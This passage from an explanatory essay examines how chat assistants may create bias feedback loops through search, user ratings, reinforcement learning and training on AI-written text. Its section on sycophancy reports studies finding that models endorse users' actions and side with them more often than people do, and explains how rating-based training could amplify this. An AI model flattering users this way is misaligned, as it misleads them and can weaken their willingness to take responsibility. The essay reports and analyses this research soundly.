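Many assistants can now search the web before answering. Searching should prevent some of the errors that Jacob and colleagues found, since it would probably turn up a real politician's record. It is less likely to fix one-sidedness, because the pages an assistant finds depend on what the user asked. The assistant in Sharma and colleagues' first experiment retrieved documents from a balanced collection, and people still asked it more one-sided questions.

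Software can broaden a question before searching. Leung and Urminsky found that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It didn't do this consistently, and in a test with 296 people, opposite questions about caffeine still led to different beliefs. An assistant that relies on the top search results may also inherit any bias in the ranking, which would join the two loops, but none of these experiments tested that possibility.

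A loop that runs through chat would be weaker if people continued to read other sources. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, examined this in two sets of browsing records. The first includes 4,394 Americans who began using chat assistants regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. After they started, they visited a larger number of different websites, and their use of search engines rose briefly. The second follows 308 people recruited from May 2025. Among those who used assistants, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one. Sessions with both chat and search covered an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about 6 for chat alone.

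So chat hadn't replaced the open web for these people, but this doesn't show that it broadened their views. People may turn to an assistant for complicated tasks that would take them to many websites anyway. Sessions with search typically lasted well over an hour and a half, long enough to include unrelated shopping and email. Gholami and colleagues call their session results descriptive, and they cite a study by Padilla and colleagues (2025) that found less searching after people adopted chat assistants. They also suggest that assistants send people to a wider range of sites than search engines do, but the same users' figures for the five minutes after a question, 0.639 and 0.644 on a concentration index that runs up to 1, differ too little to matter.

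Search engines and chat assistants are also becoming more alike. Google places AI-written summaries above some of its results, so a person who never opens a chat assistant may still read a single written answer before the links.

### Assistants that flatter

An assistant can take the user's side even when no one has deliberately biased it. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single interaction with a sycophantic assistant made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

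Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' replies described the writer as not in the wrong. In the more realistic of the preprint's two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either flattered them or didn't. After eight rounds, those with the flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

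Both groups talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether flattery strengthened people's conviction or the other assistant weakened it. The image-search experiments had the same limitation.

The conflicts were personal, so applying the results to stereotypes requires further argument. Flattery would support a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead, but it would equally support one who thinks the opposite. Across a population, it could therefore preserve each person's views and leave the average unchanged. The bias in image search is different because nearly everyone sees the same male engineers. The effect of flattery is more like the filter bubble that researchers looked for in Google's results and mostly didn't find. But those findings don't settle the matter for chat, because a chat assistant can respond to opinions that users state in the conversation or that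 are stored in its memory.

### From ratings back to the model

Experiments give some support for the steps of the loop up to the user's next question, but the case for the later steps in chat rests mainly on argument and simulation.

A search engine can learn from clicks, which are plentiful but depend heavily on a result's position in the list. A chat assistant's developer can learn from ratings, follow-up questions and whole conversations. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, chat users gave answers that agreed with them more thumbs-up on average than answers that didn't (0.29 against 0.21), but also more thumbs-down (0.08 against 0.04). These users had asked for more answers on their own side, which could explain both differences, so the figures are weak evidence that people reward agreement. The higher ratings for flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments are much stronger evidence.

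Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings can amplify flattery, and that developers have little incentive to stop it because flattered users come back. They didn't train a model to test this, but the mathematics of a common form of reinforcement learning shows how a slight preference could have a large effect. A program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer scores the assistant's answers, and the assistant is penalised for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal solution takes the odds that people prefer one answer to another, raises them to the power 1/β, and multiplies the result by the assistant's earlier odds of giving that answer rather than the other.

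Suppose an assistant agrees with users half the time, and people prefer the agreeable answer in 55 of 100 comparisons. With β at 0.1, the new odds of agreeing are (55 ÷ 45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant would agree 88% of the time. This figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict any product's behaviour, because real training seldom reaches this ideal and uses many other signals.

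The same formula could turn a widespread preference for stereotypes among users into a strong tendency in the assistant's answers. But in OpenAI's own tests, reinforcement learning made gender biases much smaller. Training scores can reflect a developer's rules as well as users' preferences, and those rules can penalise stereotypes. Whether training reinforces or reduces a bias therefore depends on who judges the answers and what instructions they follow, and outsiders usually don't know either.

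Training on ratings would also differ from flattery within one conversation. A single model trained on everyone's ratings will tend to produce what most raters like, so a stereotype that the majority shares could spread to users who never held it. Memory, by contrast, can preserve a minority's prejudice in those users' accounts without affecting anyone else.

### When models learn from AI-written text

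People publish text that assistants wrote, and later models may learn from it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, simulated a similar loop by training successive generations of models on data that earlier models had produced or labelled. The models could become less accurate and less fair, and minority groups could become rarer in the data. This sometimes happened even when the original data were balanced. The experiments used image data, so they show that such a loop is possible in machine learning but don't measure it in chat assistants.

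In the earlier example of a model that squares the odds when it writes, women made up 30% of the people in a certain job in the human-written training text but only about 16% in the model's stories. How much further the share would fall in later models depends on how much human text they learn from. If a second model learned only from those stories and also squared the odds, the share would fall to about 3%, and a third model would bring it down to 0.1%. If nine-tenths of each model's training text still came from the original human writers, the share would settle at about 14%, close to the first model's 16%. With equal amounts of human and AI text, it would settle at about 4%.

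Balanced data offer only limited protection against bias. If chance gave one sex 51% of the characters instead of 50%, and each new model learned only from the last one's stories, that share would rise to 52%, 54%, 58% and then 65%. Models that choose words exactly in proportion to the training text wouldn't amplify the imbalance this way, though rare characters could still disappear by chance in a small sample.

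In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop that includes the users. Models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what those users go on to write. Over time this could reduce the variety of ideas and lock in false ones. They simulated the process with language models in place of people, then looked for signs of it in real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset. The variety of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower.

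Those falls are consistent with a loop, but they have simpler explanations. A new version may give more uniform answers because its developer changed the post-training, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. WildChat's users and their reasons for using it also changed over time. To attribute the falls to a loop, researchers would need to know what OpenAI trained each version on. Less variety also doesn't necessarily mean more social bias, since a model could cover fewer ideas and still treat women and men more equally.

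### What can weaken the return path

Developers could filter out training data that an AI probably wrote, but text that an AI only edited or lightly assisted with is hard to recognise. They can also remove hateful or stereotyped material, though crude filters create biases of their own. Jacob and colleagues cite research by Dodge and colleagues (2021) on C4, a large collection of web text used for training. C4's makers had excluded text about gay and lesbian people because they treated words such as "queer" as offensive. A model trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of how gay and lesbian people describe themselves.

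Post-training can correct a bias that the filters missed, as it did in OpenAI's tests. If it halved a bias in every generation, it would cancel a loop that doubled the bias each time. But developers correct only the biases they test for. OpenAI's recent name tests leave out race, so they could miss a loop that strengthened a racial stereotype.

Wyllie and colleagues simulated a more deliberate intervention, choosing training examples so that each group was properly represented. This improved fairness even when other parts of the loop were making it worse. Applying it to a chat assistant would be harder, because most text doesn't state which groups its author or characters belong to, and somebody would have to decide what proper representation means.

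New human writing weakens the loop by diluting the text earlier models wrote, as the calculation about stories shows. But that writing may be no less prejudiced, and some groups produce more of it than others. Older people send few of the messages ChatGPT receives, so a model trained on new conversations would learn far more about how younger people see older people than about how older people see themselves.
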